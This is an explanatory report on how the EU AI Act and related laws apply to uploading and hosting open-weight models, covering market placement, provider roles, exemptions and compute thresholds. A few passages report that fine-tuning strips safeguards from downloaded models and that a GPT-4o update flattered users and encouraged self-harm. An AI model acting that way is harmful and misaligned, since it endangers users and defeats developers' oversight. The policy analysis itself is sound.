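# Marginal-risk thresholds for regulating the hosting of open-weight AI models

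## Open-weight models, public repositories and the question of when rules apply

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training and uses to turn a question or a picture into a useful answer. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with the files and enough computing power to load them can run the model without further help from the company that trained it.

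Developers usually publish weights through a repository, an online service that stores model files for download. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one, and Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart called ModelScope. The uploader is the person or organisation that puts the files in the repository, and the host is the company that operates it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers when they place a model on the EU market, which roughly means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business. Much of the argument over open releases, however, is about marginal risk, which is the risk with a release minus the risk without it. Its size depends on the baseline, the state of the world to which the release is compared. Could a legislator use marginal risk to define when a model is placed on the market, so that an upload that adds very little risk would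 fall outside the law altogether?

### What a download allows

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, arranges the ways companies share models on a scale from closed to open. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use. Next come chatbots, and then APIs, which let other people's software send requests to a model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Downloadable weights come after that, and the scale ends with releases that also include the training data and code.

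Few models reach that far end, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source" for most of them. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence terms and come without training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The label has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain when providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's duties, and making a model downloadable is not enough to qualify.

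The biggest practical change comes when people can download a model rather than only use it through an API. A company that runs its own model can screen questions and answers with separate programs, but someone who downloads the weights can simply leave those programs off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but fine-tuning removes them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removal more laborious. The developer also receives no logs from a downloaded model and cannot cut off a user by closing an account.

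The same freedom produces most of the benefits. People adapt open-weight models to minority languages that no large company serves well, and hospitals or law firms can run them without sending confidential records to anyone else. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, outside researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier without asking the developer for access.

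### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone use it.

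Bengio and colleagues call deleting a model's files from a repository a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may never find another copy. Deletion does much less to stop a determined person, because somebody may have saved the files or uploaded them elsewhere. So the claim that a release is irreversible strictly applies only to the most motivated users, who are also the ones people worry about most when the feared harm is a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon.

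### From developer to modified copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, went through the usual stages in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

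In late October the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and through its API, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. In the meantime, people could use the model but not download its weights. Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described only an intention at that stage. No outsider could check the company's test results.

Moonshot AI uploaded *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* to Hugging Face in early November from its own account, under a licence specific to the model. Moonshot is both the developer and the uploader, and Hugging Face is the host. The developer and uploader can be different parties, as when someone else downloads the files and uploads them to another repository.

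Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but running it takes serious equipment. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits each. 问舟 (2026) concludes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site ITHome, that a single machine with a consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running it. So the people who can run it are mostly companies, universities and cloud providers, plus whoever rents machines from them. Many other open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop.

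The downloader can then make a derivative, which is a model produced by altering, merging or compressing another. Even compressing the model to 4 bits produces a derivative, and fine-tuning it produces a different one. The modifier may upload the result under a new name, and the next person may start from there. According to Casper and colleagues, open-weight models often pass through many such stages in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to work out who should answer for a harm. The European Commission places a provider's duties on a person who makes significant modifications, but not on one who makes minor changes.

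People use "hosting" to mean both storing a model's files and running a model so that others can query it. Bengio and colleagues use it both ways, writing of "hosted access" to chatbots and of "hosting platforms" such as Hugging Face. The two activities give very different kinds of control. A company that runs a model can block requests, shut out users and quickly replace the model, whereas a repository operator can take down a page but cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

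One business can both store a model's files for download and run the model for customers, and someone who downloads the files can start running the model in a minute. The Hugging Face page for K3.1 Pro includes a short command that starts a server, and anyone with enough hardware can use it to run the model and sell access. In what follows, "hosting" means storing files for download.

### Why the timing matters now

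Open-weight models used to be a weaker class of product than closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models and Amazon Ergo, whose weights had been released two days earlier, led the American ones. They matched the levels closed models had reached about three and six months earlier, respectively. If that lag holds, a worrying capability in a closed model may appear in a downloadable one within a year. It may not, because a general score can hide a gap in a particular skill. Moonshot tried to create such a gap by trimming exploit-writing.

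Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, still apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*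 (2026).

Under this scheme, a provider who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, while one who does so today must comply immediately.

Powers to order a model's withdrawal are harder to apply to open weights. A company that runs a model can obey such an order, but if the weights are public, the order might clear the official page while copies elsewhere kept working. Uploading the weights may trigger the provider's duties, but it cannot be reversed, so a rule that takes effect only afterwards may come too late to prevent much. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by starting one duty earlier. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

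### Trigger, tier and release decision

Someone might say that regulators should leave a new open-weight model alone because it adds nothing to what people can already download. This could mean that the law should not apply to the model at all, that the law should apply lightly, or just that the developer should feel free to publish. People often switch between these claims, but they need different arguments.

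The trigger is the event that makes a law apply. In the AI Act, the trigger is placing a model on the market, which is a yes-or-no condition.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes the AI Act's two main tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers in general must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, although the open-source exemptions lift some of these duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

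The release decision is whether to publish a model's weights, and in what form. The developer usually makes it, as Moonshot did when it chose to publish K3.1 Pro with weaker hacking skills, whatever the law required. A government could take that choice away by banning open releases. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

A model's legal status does not determine whether its weights should be published. A modest general-purpose model that raises little concern can fall under the law's lower tier and be fine to publish. A model built only to design toxins might fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, because it does just one thing, and still be very dangerous to publish. A developer could also file every document the Commission requires for a model whose weights it should not release.

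If K3.1 Pro is on the EU market and adds little to the risk Kimi K3 already posed, the consequences for Moonshot depend on how marginal risk is used. If it determined whether the rules applied, Moonshot would not have to give the Commission anything for the new model, not even a summary of its training content. If it determined which tier of obligations applied, Moonshot would still have to do the basic paperwork but might avoid the heavier work on risk. If it guided the release decision, low marginal risk would only remove one reason to withhold the weights.

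These uses also put very different demands on the evidence. A developer deciding whether to publish can spend weeks on private tests and accept a rough answer. A trigger has to work for people who have run no tests, including a stranger who uploads a modified copy and a host that stores the files. They need to know on the day of the upload whether the rules apply. Yet Bengio and colleagues describe estimating how a release will change risk as complex and dependent on context, and they warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. Triggering rules is therefore the hardest of these uses for marginal risk. The main question is whether marginal risk can work as a trigger, but it could fail at that and still be useful for tiers and release decisions.

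## When an upload counts as placing a model on the EU market

Under Article 3(9) of the AI Act, placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. An upload therefore counts if it is the first time the model is supplied on the EU market and the uploader is acting commercially.

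Neither entry mentions risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk a few lines earlier in the same list, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act uses this concept elsewhere, but not to determine whether a model has been placed on the market. A company that uploads a harmless general-purpose model places it on the market for the same reasons as a company that uploads a dangerous one.

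Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has said it will follow the guidelines in doing so.

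The European Commission approved the guidelines as a draft in July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), formal adoption was to follow once translations were ready, and the Commission now offers the guidelines in all 24 official languages. Some paragraph references in the July text are wrong. For example, it cites paragraph 60 for a threshold that is in paragraph 63, so section numbers are safer to cite.

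The model also has to be general-purpose, and here too the Commission chose a test that does not involve risk. Under its rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on a large amount of data. A model that used ten times as much computing but can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because it does one narrow job. The Commission used computing power because many people have to work out whether the rules apply to them, and it wanted conditions that are simple to check.

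### The Commission's examples

Section 3.1.2 of the guidelines gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. One is a model's first upload to a public repository or similar online catalogue, if people can download it directly on the EU market. An upload to Hugging Face or ModelScope closely fits this example.

Most of the others are also ways of getting a model to customers, such as an API, a software library, a cloud service, a physical copy or a chatbot. The list builds on recital 97 of the Act, which already mentions direct downloads. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before a law's articles.)

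Under the last example, a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Nobody outside the company receives the model, so the Commission is reading "supply" very widely.

The examples do not settle every case. The Commission wants people to read them case by case, together with the Act's definitions and the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules. The current Blue Guide, from 2022, deals mainly with physical goods like toys, lifts and machinery, so some of it is awkward to apply to a file.

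### What "first" means for a file

For an ordinary product, "first" applies to each item. DG GROW (2024), the Commission department responsible for industry, explains in slides that each individual product can be placed on the market only once, so every toaster has its own first sale. This does not fit model weights well, because the ten-thousandth download is identical to the first and nobody manufactured it separately.

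In the guidelines, the Commission considers the model rather than each copy, and it defines a model broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it acquires its general abilities. Any later work on it by the same provider, before or after release, counts as work on the same model.

Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If both come from one pre-training run and Moonshot had already supplied K3 in the EU, the Commission would treat them as the same model. K3.1 Pro would then already be on the market, and the November upload would not place it there again.

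The European Commission accepts this result in its answers to common questions about the Act. A release that a company presents as new is not necessarily a new model, and outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether it is one. A release today might get the extra time given to models placed on the market before August 2025. The Commission says it chose this approach for legal certainty, because it is currently hard to say which later changes are big enough to make a new model.

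Even if K3.1 Pro is a new model, the upload was probably not its first supply, because Moonshot had already opened the API when it published the weights. An API launch counts just as an upload does, so if customers in the EU could use the API, Moonshot's duties as provider began when the API opened. A single customer would be enough, because the Commission also counts supplying a model to one company in the EU that builds on it.

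So publishing the weights, which let strangers run the model without its safeguards, may not have counted as a separate placing on the market. However, the Commission expects providers of models in the Act's strictest class to keep assessing risk throughout the model's life, which may include fuller assessments before key decisions. Publishing the weights would presumably be one of those decisions.

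"First" also means first in the EU. Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, a second-hand machine from outside the EU has to meet EU rules when it enters the EU market for the first time, even if its maker built it before those rules applied. By the same logic, a model that people have used in Asia for a year can still be new to the EU market.

Under product law, risk does help determine whether an overhauled product counts as new. The Blue Guide treats such a product as new if it meets three conditions: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is of a different kind or the level of risk has increased; and someone supplies the product again.

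This test compares the product with the same product before the overhaul, so it only slightly resembles a marginal-risk test, which would compare it with everything else people can already get. It also only determines whether the product is new. If it is, supplying it counts as placing it on the market in the usual way, however small the increase in risk. The Commission drew on this part of the Blue Guide when it considered people who modify someone else's model, though its working rule for them is a computing-power threshold.

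### Which uploads reach the EU market

Under the Blue Guide, an online offer is on the EU market if the seller targets end users in the EU, that is, directs its activities to a member state in any way. This test was clearly written for shipped goods, because the Guide refers to websites with "an ordering and shipping system". *The New Blue* (2022), the law firm Cooley's review of the current edition, notes a new passage under which physical delivery to an EU buyer is irrefutable confirmation that a product is on the EU market.

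A download involves no physical shipment, a repository page is usually open to the whole world, and the uploader may never have thought about Europe. Someone could therefore argue that the upload targets nobody in particular. The Commission's repository example refers only to direct download "on the Union market" and does not address this argument. The Commission would probably reject it, given that it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply, but a court might be more sympathetic.

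A developer can also try to stay out of the EU. Suppose an American company supplies a model only outside the EU, and a firm in Lyon builds the model into software that it sells in France. In the Commission's view, the model reaches the EU market when the software does. The American company is then the provider, although it never dealt with anyone in the EU.

The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover both distribution and use, including use inside systems meant for the EU market. If the Lyon firm goes ahead anyway, it becomes the provider and has to publish a summary of the training content for a model it did not train, which could be difficult if the developer will not help.

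The Commission describes this rule for models first supplied outside the EU. It does not explain whether a licence clause is enough when people in the EU can still download the model. A cautious developer would also block downloads from the EU.

### A company, a university lab and a hobbyist

A free upload places a model on the EU market only if it is part of a commercial activity. The Blue Guide's test is whether someone supplies a product in a business-related context, which depends on how regularly they supply it, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit organisation can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should not, in principle, count as commercial.

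Uploads by companies are easy to classify. Moonshot gives away the weights of K3.1 Pro and also offers the model through its API, so the free download is plainly part of its business. A company that sells nothing alongside its model would still have trouble arguing that the release was private, because Article 3(10) covers free supply and companies usually publish models to attract customers, staff or investors.

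University labs are harder to classify. A lab that uploads one model with the paper describing it, so that others can check the results, and then moves on to something else is probably not acting commercially. But if it publishes a new version every few months and an industrial sponsor builds products on each one, being a university will do little to show that the uploads are non-commercial. Many labs fall between these cases and could not be sure, on the day of the upload, whether it counted as commercial.

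The Commission seems to want most academic models left out. When it first proposed a different computing threshold for general-purpose models, its reference examples included several trained with less than 10²³ operations. It changed the threshold after deciding that those models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The change helps labs with small budgets, but a lab with access to a national supercomputer may exceed the threshold and still has to consider whether its activity is commercial.

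A hobbyist who occasionally uploads a weekend project is close to the Blue Guide's example of someone who is not trading. Few hobbyists can afford to train a general-purpose model from scratch. Most modify other people's models, and the Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change is substantial.

It is unclear whether a hobbyist who uploads something every week and takes paid commissions is acting commercially. Being a private individual is not a complete defence, because the 2022 Blue Guide no longer includes the earlier guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial, as Cooley points out.

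The commercial test can produce results that look perverse in terms of safety. A hobbyist's general-purpose model that is unusually good at writing malware could fail to count as placed on the market, while a company's small, harmless chatbot model does count. People who want the trigger to follow risk will see this as a strong argument for changing it. But the test exists to separate trade from private life, not to rank models by danger.

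### Research before and after release

The Act has two exclusions for research. One is in the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exclusion covers a lab's unreleased experiments, but the lab can't use it to determine whether an upload counts as placing a model on the market, because the exclusion itself depends on whether that has happened.

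The other exclusion, in Article 2(6), fully exempts models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development from the Act. But once a lab publishes weights under an open licence, anyone can build a product with them, and a regulator could reasonably question whether science is still the model's sole purpose.

Opinions differ on how much protection this gives. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says that many researchers who build general-purpose models for scientific purposes fall entirely outside the Act, as does development outside commercial activity. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's exceptions often don't match what AI researchers do. The second view seems more accurate for labs that publish their weights, because publishing is a normal part of research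 in this field and is also when other people's commercial uses begin.

A cautious lab might therefore license its model for research use only. That would help it show a scientific purpose, but it would also rule out the open-source exemption. If the Commission later decided that the lab had been acting commercially, the lab would have to meet the full set of duties, including some from which a more permissive licence would have exempted it.

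### What the open-source exemption removes

Every provider of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare two sets of documentation, one for the authorities and one for companies that build on the model. A provider based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU.

The open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), removes the duties to provide both sets of documentation and to appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption is based on recital 102, which treats models released this way as already transparent. It is partial because someone who downloads a model can inspect its structure but usually learns little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

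The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the class the Act regulates most strictly. K3.1 Pro may well fall into this class, given where it stands among open-weight models.

Other models must meet several conditions. The first is a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The Commission would reject a licence that is limited to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. A developer may require credit and comparable terms for modified versions. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular groups.

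Developers may check who is downloading, but they may not unfairly turn people away, for instance because of their country of origin. A licence that shuts out the EU would therefore almost certainly not qualify for the open-source exemption. If the firm in Lyon became the provider by ignoring such a licence, it could not claim the exemption either, and it would owe the documentation as well as the training summary.

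Under recital 103, the developer also must not monetise the model, for example by charging for access. The Commission also treats it as monetisation to let academics use a model free while companies pay, to make users buy support to get access, or to offer the model only on the provider's own site, where users must pay or are shown paid advertising. The same applies to collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure.

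A company can publish free weights and also sell support or a premium version with advanced features, as long as nobody has to buy anything to use the free model. Deals between microenterprises, the smallest class of business, do not count as monetisation.

Commercial activity and monetisation are separate tests. A company that gives its weights away to win customers for an optional service is acting commercially, so the model is on the market. But the company may not be monetising the model, and in that case it can use the exemption.

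Finally, the weights have to be public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. That information should cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system. A promise to publish is not enough, so a developer that opens an API two weeks before uploading the weights cannot rely on the exemption during those two weeks, even if its licence turns out to be open.

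The Act still applies to the upload. The exemption is for providers, and a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market. If free uploads did not count as placing a model on the market, nobody would have to write the copyright policy and training summary that the Act requires even for exempt models.

The Act treats open-source AI systems differently from open-source models. A system is a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), another law firm's guide, explains that Article 2 exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with limits that include prohibited and high-risk systems. The legislators could therefore have written a full exclusion for open-source general-purpose models, but they gave them a shorter list of duties instead.

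### The older reading of the recitals

Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, read the Act more generously than this. It proposed amendments on the understanding that the Act's recitals kept free releases on repositories off the market. On that reading, uploading weights for free would not place a model on the EU market, and there would be little reason to argue about a marginal-risk threshold for free uploads.

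Recital 103 retains a trace of the idea, providing that making components available through open repositories is not, in itself, monetisation. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, used this recital to help interpret "placing on the market", which is understandable because the definition of that term does not address repositories.

But the recital is narrower than that. It explains who loses the benefit of the open-source exceptions, which developers need only if the law would otherwise apply to them. Article 3(10) also states that free supply can be commercial, and a recital cannot override an article. Under the recital, uploaders do not lose the exemption simply by using Hugging Face.

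The European Commission takes the same view. Its questions and answers on the guidelines include downloads among the ways a model can first become available on the EU market. Elsewhere it states that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market". "Can" is the right word because a lab or a hobbyist may still be acting outside commercial activity. For a company, the generous reading now looks very weak, though the Court of Justice could still accept part of it.

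The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, appears not to have changed what counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's summary of its proposal mentions no change to that definition or to the open-source exemption. It covers matters such as the timetable for high-risk systems, relief for smaller companies and central supervision by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, while the starting date for general-purpose models has not moved.

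## Who is responsible for a hosted model: uploader, platform or modifier

The Commission's guidelines give four examples of who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. In one, actor A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that actor C runs, and A is the provider.

When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, it was in A's position and Hugging Face was in C's. Moonshot therefore has the provider's duties, and Hugging Face does not become a provider just by hosting the files. The example does not settle whether C has any other duty, such as checking that A has published its training summary or removing the model if A has not. The European Commission also notes that the guidelines cover only the AI Act, so C may have duties under other EU laws.

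A host can also be a provider. Alibaba uploads its own Qwen models to its repository, ModelScope. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes models on Hugging Face, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, 2026). Once such a deal closes, one corporate group provides some of the models in the repository and hosts everyone else's.

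### Why the AI Act has no role for a repository

A company that only stores model weights, such as C, is not a provider, importer or distributor under the Act. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. The importer role also covers only AI systems, and model weights on their own are not a system, as *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, confirms.

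Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, trace this gap to the Act's apparent assumption that a developer deals directly with each customer under a contract. In practice, many models reach their users through platforms. When the paper came out, Google's Model Garden offered more than 130 models, Microsoft's Azure catalogue had more than 1,700, and Hugging Face had far more than either. These platforms could tell a model's users about a serious flaw or a corrected version, but the Act gives them no role in doing so.

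Meyers and colleagues do not think the platform should be classed as a provider, because the model may already be on the market through another channel and a business that only distributes models could not carry out many of a provider's duties. Hugging Face, for example, cannot summarise the training content of a model that Moonshot trained. Meyers and colleagues also think it would be strange to regulate a pure repository in the same way as a commercial cloud platform, and suggest that an operator's role should depend partly on how much it supervises or selects the models it offers.

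Amazon and Microsoft, which both run commercial model platforms, supported the CERRE project, so a reader might discount its advice on how strictly to treat them, but the gap is plain from the Act's definitions.

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) calls Hugging Face the definitive hub for people who want to "democratize" AI, and cites earlier research in which a small fraction of the site's repositories accounted for most of the activity. A host can't reasonably be expected to review two million repositories by hand, but it could look closely at the few hundred that most people use.

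### What other EU laws ask of a host

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries, has rules for hosts, and the AI Act leaves its liability rules unchanged. Under Article 6, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it quickly removes the content or blocks access once it finds out. Under Article 8, authorities may not require a host to monitor everything its users upload.

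Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. If a careful host could tell from a report, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal, the report gives the host knowledge of it and puts the host's protection at risk. A host that removes content must generally tell the uploader why. A repository that shows its files to the public is also an online platform. Unless it is a small business, it must let users contest its decisions and must suspend people who frequently upload manifestly illegal content.

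These duties cover illegal content, which is not the same as dangerous content. If someone reports a copy of a language model that no longer refuses harmful requests, the host has to remove it only if an EU or national law forbids that copy, though it may choose to remove it under its own terms.

A report claiming that A never published a training summary is harder to deal with. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to, such as the sale of products that break EU rules. Someone could argue that an upload in breach of the AI Act also counts as illegal content. But to check, the host would have to work out whether the model is general-purpose, whether A is acting commercially and whether A has until August 2027 to comply, which looks very much like a detailed legal examination.

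In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai handled several controversial uploads. They consider models unusually difficult to moderate because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. Moderators can usually judge a photograph by looking at it, but weight files look alike, so they have to run a model with the right prompts to learn what it does.

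In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The case is only a rough guide for model repositories, because it concerned images on a social network and X is subject to extra duties. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, must assess the wider risks of their services. Hugging Face had about 18 million users worldwide in September 2026, although the legal count can also include visitors without an account.

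The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, deals with repositories more directly. Its recital 20 explains that hosting products on open repositories, including package managers and collaboration platforms, does not in itself amount to making them available on the market. The repository's operator is a distributor only if it supplies the software on the EU market itself, in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uploads its own commercial software to the repository can still be the manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties.

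The AI Act has no such recital, but the two laws define "making available on the market" in almost the same words, so a court could well reach the same result for models. The Commission's example of A and C also supports this reading. The analogy should not extend beyond hosts, because the Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software as outside commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it, while the AI Act, from the same year, treats a company that gives its model away as a provider with fewer duties.

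### Re-uploads

Suppose A has placed a model on the EU market, and B uploads an identical copy to another repository. B is not the model's provider, because a provider must have developed the model or had someone develop it. B's upload is also not the model's first supply in the EU. A keeps its duties, and B takes on none under the rules for general-purpose models.

The result is less satisfactory if A never supplied the model in the EU. B may have copied it from a repository that serves only Asia, or from a leak. B's upload is then the first supply on the EU market, but B did not develop the model. A company like the firm in Lyon can become the provider under the rule on building a model into a system, but that rule does not mention someone who only copies the files. The importer would normally be responsible for goods from outside the EU, but the AI Act has no importer role for models.

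B could also publish A's model under B's own name. Under Article 25, someone who puts their name on another company's high-risk AI system becomes its provider, but there is no equivalent rule for models.

### Compressed copies

If Moonshot compresses K3.1 Pro, the Commission regards the result as the same model because Moonshot is the original provider. The rule for modifiers applies when anyone else compresses it. Standard compression involves little or no further training, so a modifier who does only that will almost never become a provider.

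This seems sensible as far as the model's abilities go, since a compressed copy is usually a little worse than the original. But compression can affect risk by letting more people use the model, for instance if it then runs on a laptop instead of a rented server. A marginal-risk assessment would have to consider those extra users, which a test based on training compute would not measure.

### Running a model for other people

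Some repositories also run models. The 2025 study *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* describes two ways Hugging Face did so in early 2025. Visitors could try a model through a panel on its page, which Hugging Face switched on by default for public models, and people could publish small apps built on models in "Spaces".

Here the visitor gets a model with an interface, which together form an AI system, so the Act's roles for systems can apply. In a Space, the system's provider is most likely the person who built the app. The panels are harder to classify because Hugging Face supplies the interface and infrastructure while the model's owner controls the settings. Hugging Face could be the system's distributor, or perhaps its provider. Distributors have specific duties only for high-risk systems, so being classified as one would change little for most models.

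A company that runs someone else's model does not become the model's provider if the developer has already placed it on the market. But *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that platforms running other companies' models add their own controls, so a request has to satisfy both the developer's rules and the platform's.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes another developer's model becomes a provider. In the Commission's view, they do only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

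Like the Blue Guide's test for overhauled products, the Commission's test for modified models compares the new version with the original, partly on risk. Its indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission does not ask modifiers to measure the difference in risk.

For many language models, the Commission gives a simple way to estimate that computing power:

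compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a fragment of a word), so training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so the parameter count cancels out of the comparison. The rule then depends only on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means more than 5 trillion.

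If a modifier does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of the Act's general thresholds. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ (a third of 10²⁵) for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) for any other general-purpose model. The table assumes that the 100-billion-parameter model is not in the systemic-risk class.

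| | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold when the modifier knows the original figure | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold when the modifier does not know it | about 56 billion | about 3.3 × 10²² |
| Small fine-tuning run | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

A modifier who cannot find out the original model's training compute faces a threshold 90 times lower than one who can. Developers therefore help modifiers by publishing the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it. The small fine-tuning run is thousands of times below even the lower threshold.

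Merging does not fit this scheme well. Averaging the weights of two models takes hardly any computing power. When the Commission decides whether a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, it counts the computing that went into all the merged weights, but it does not explain whether the same applies to the one-third test. If it does, a hobbyist who merges two equally large models goes well over the one-third threshold, and if it does not, practically nobody who merges models will ever reach it.

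### The case for the one-third rule and the case against it

The Commission expects a modification on this scale to change a model so much that authorities and companies building on it need new information. The modifier will probably also have used a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the training summary. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission thinks its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

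The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike. Training a large model takes more computing power than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would have caught modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

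A modifier who qualifies as a provider has to document only the changes, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. If the parent model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk.

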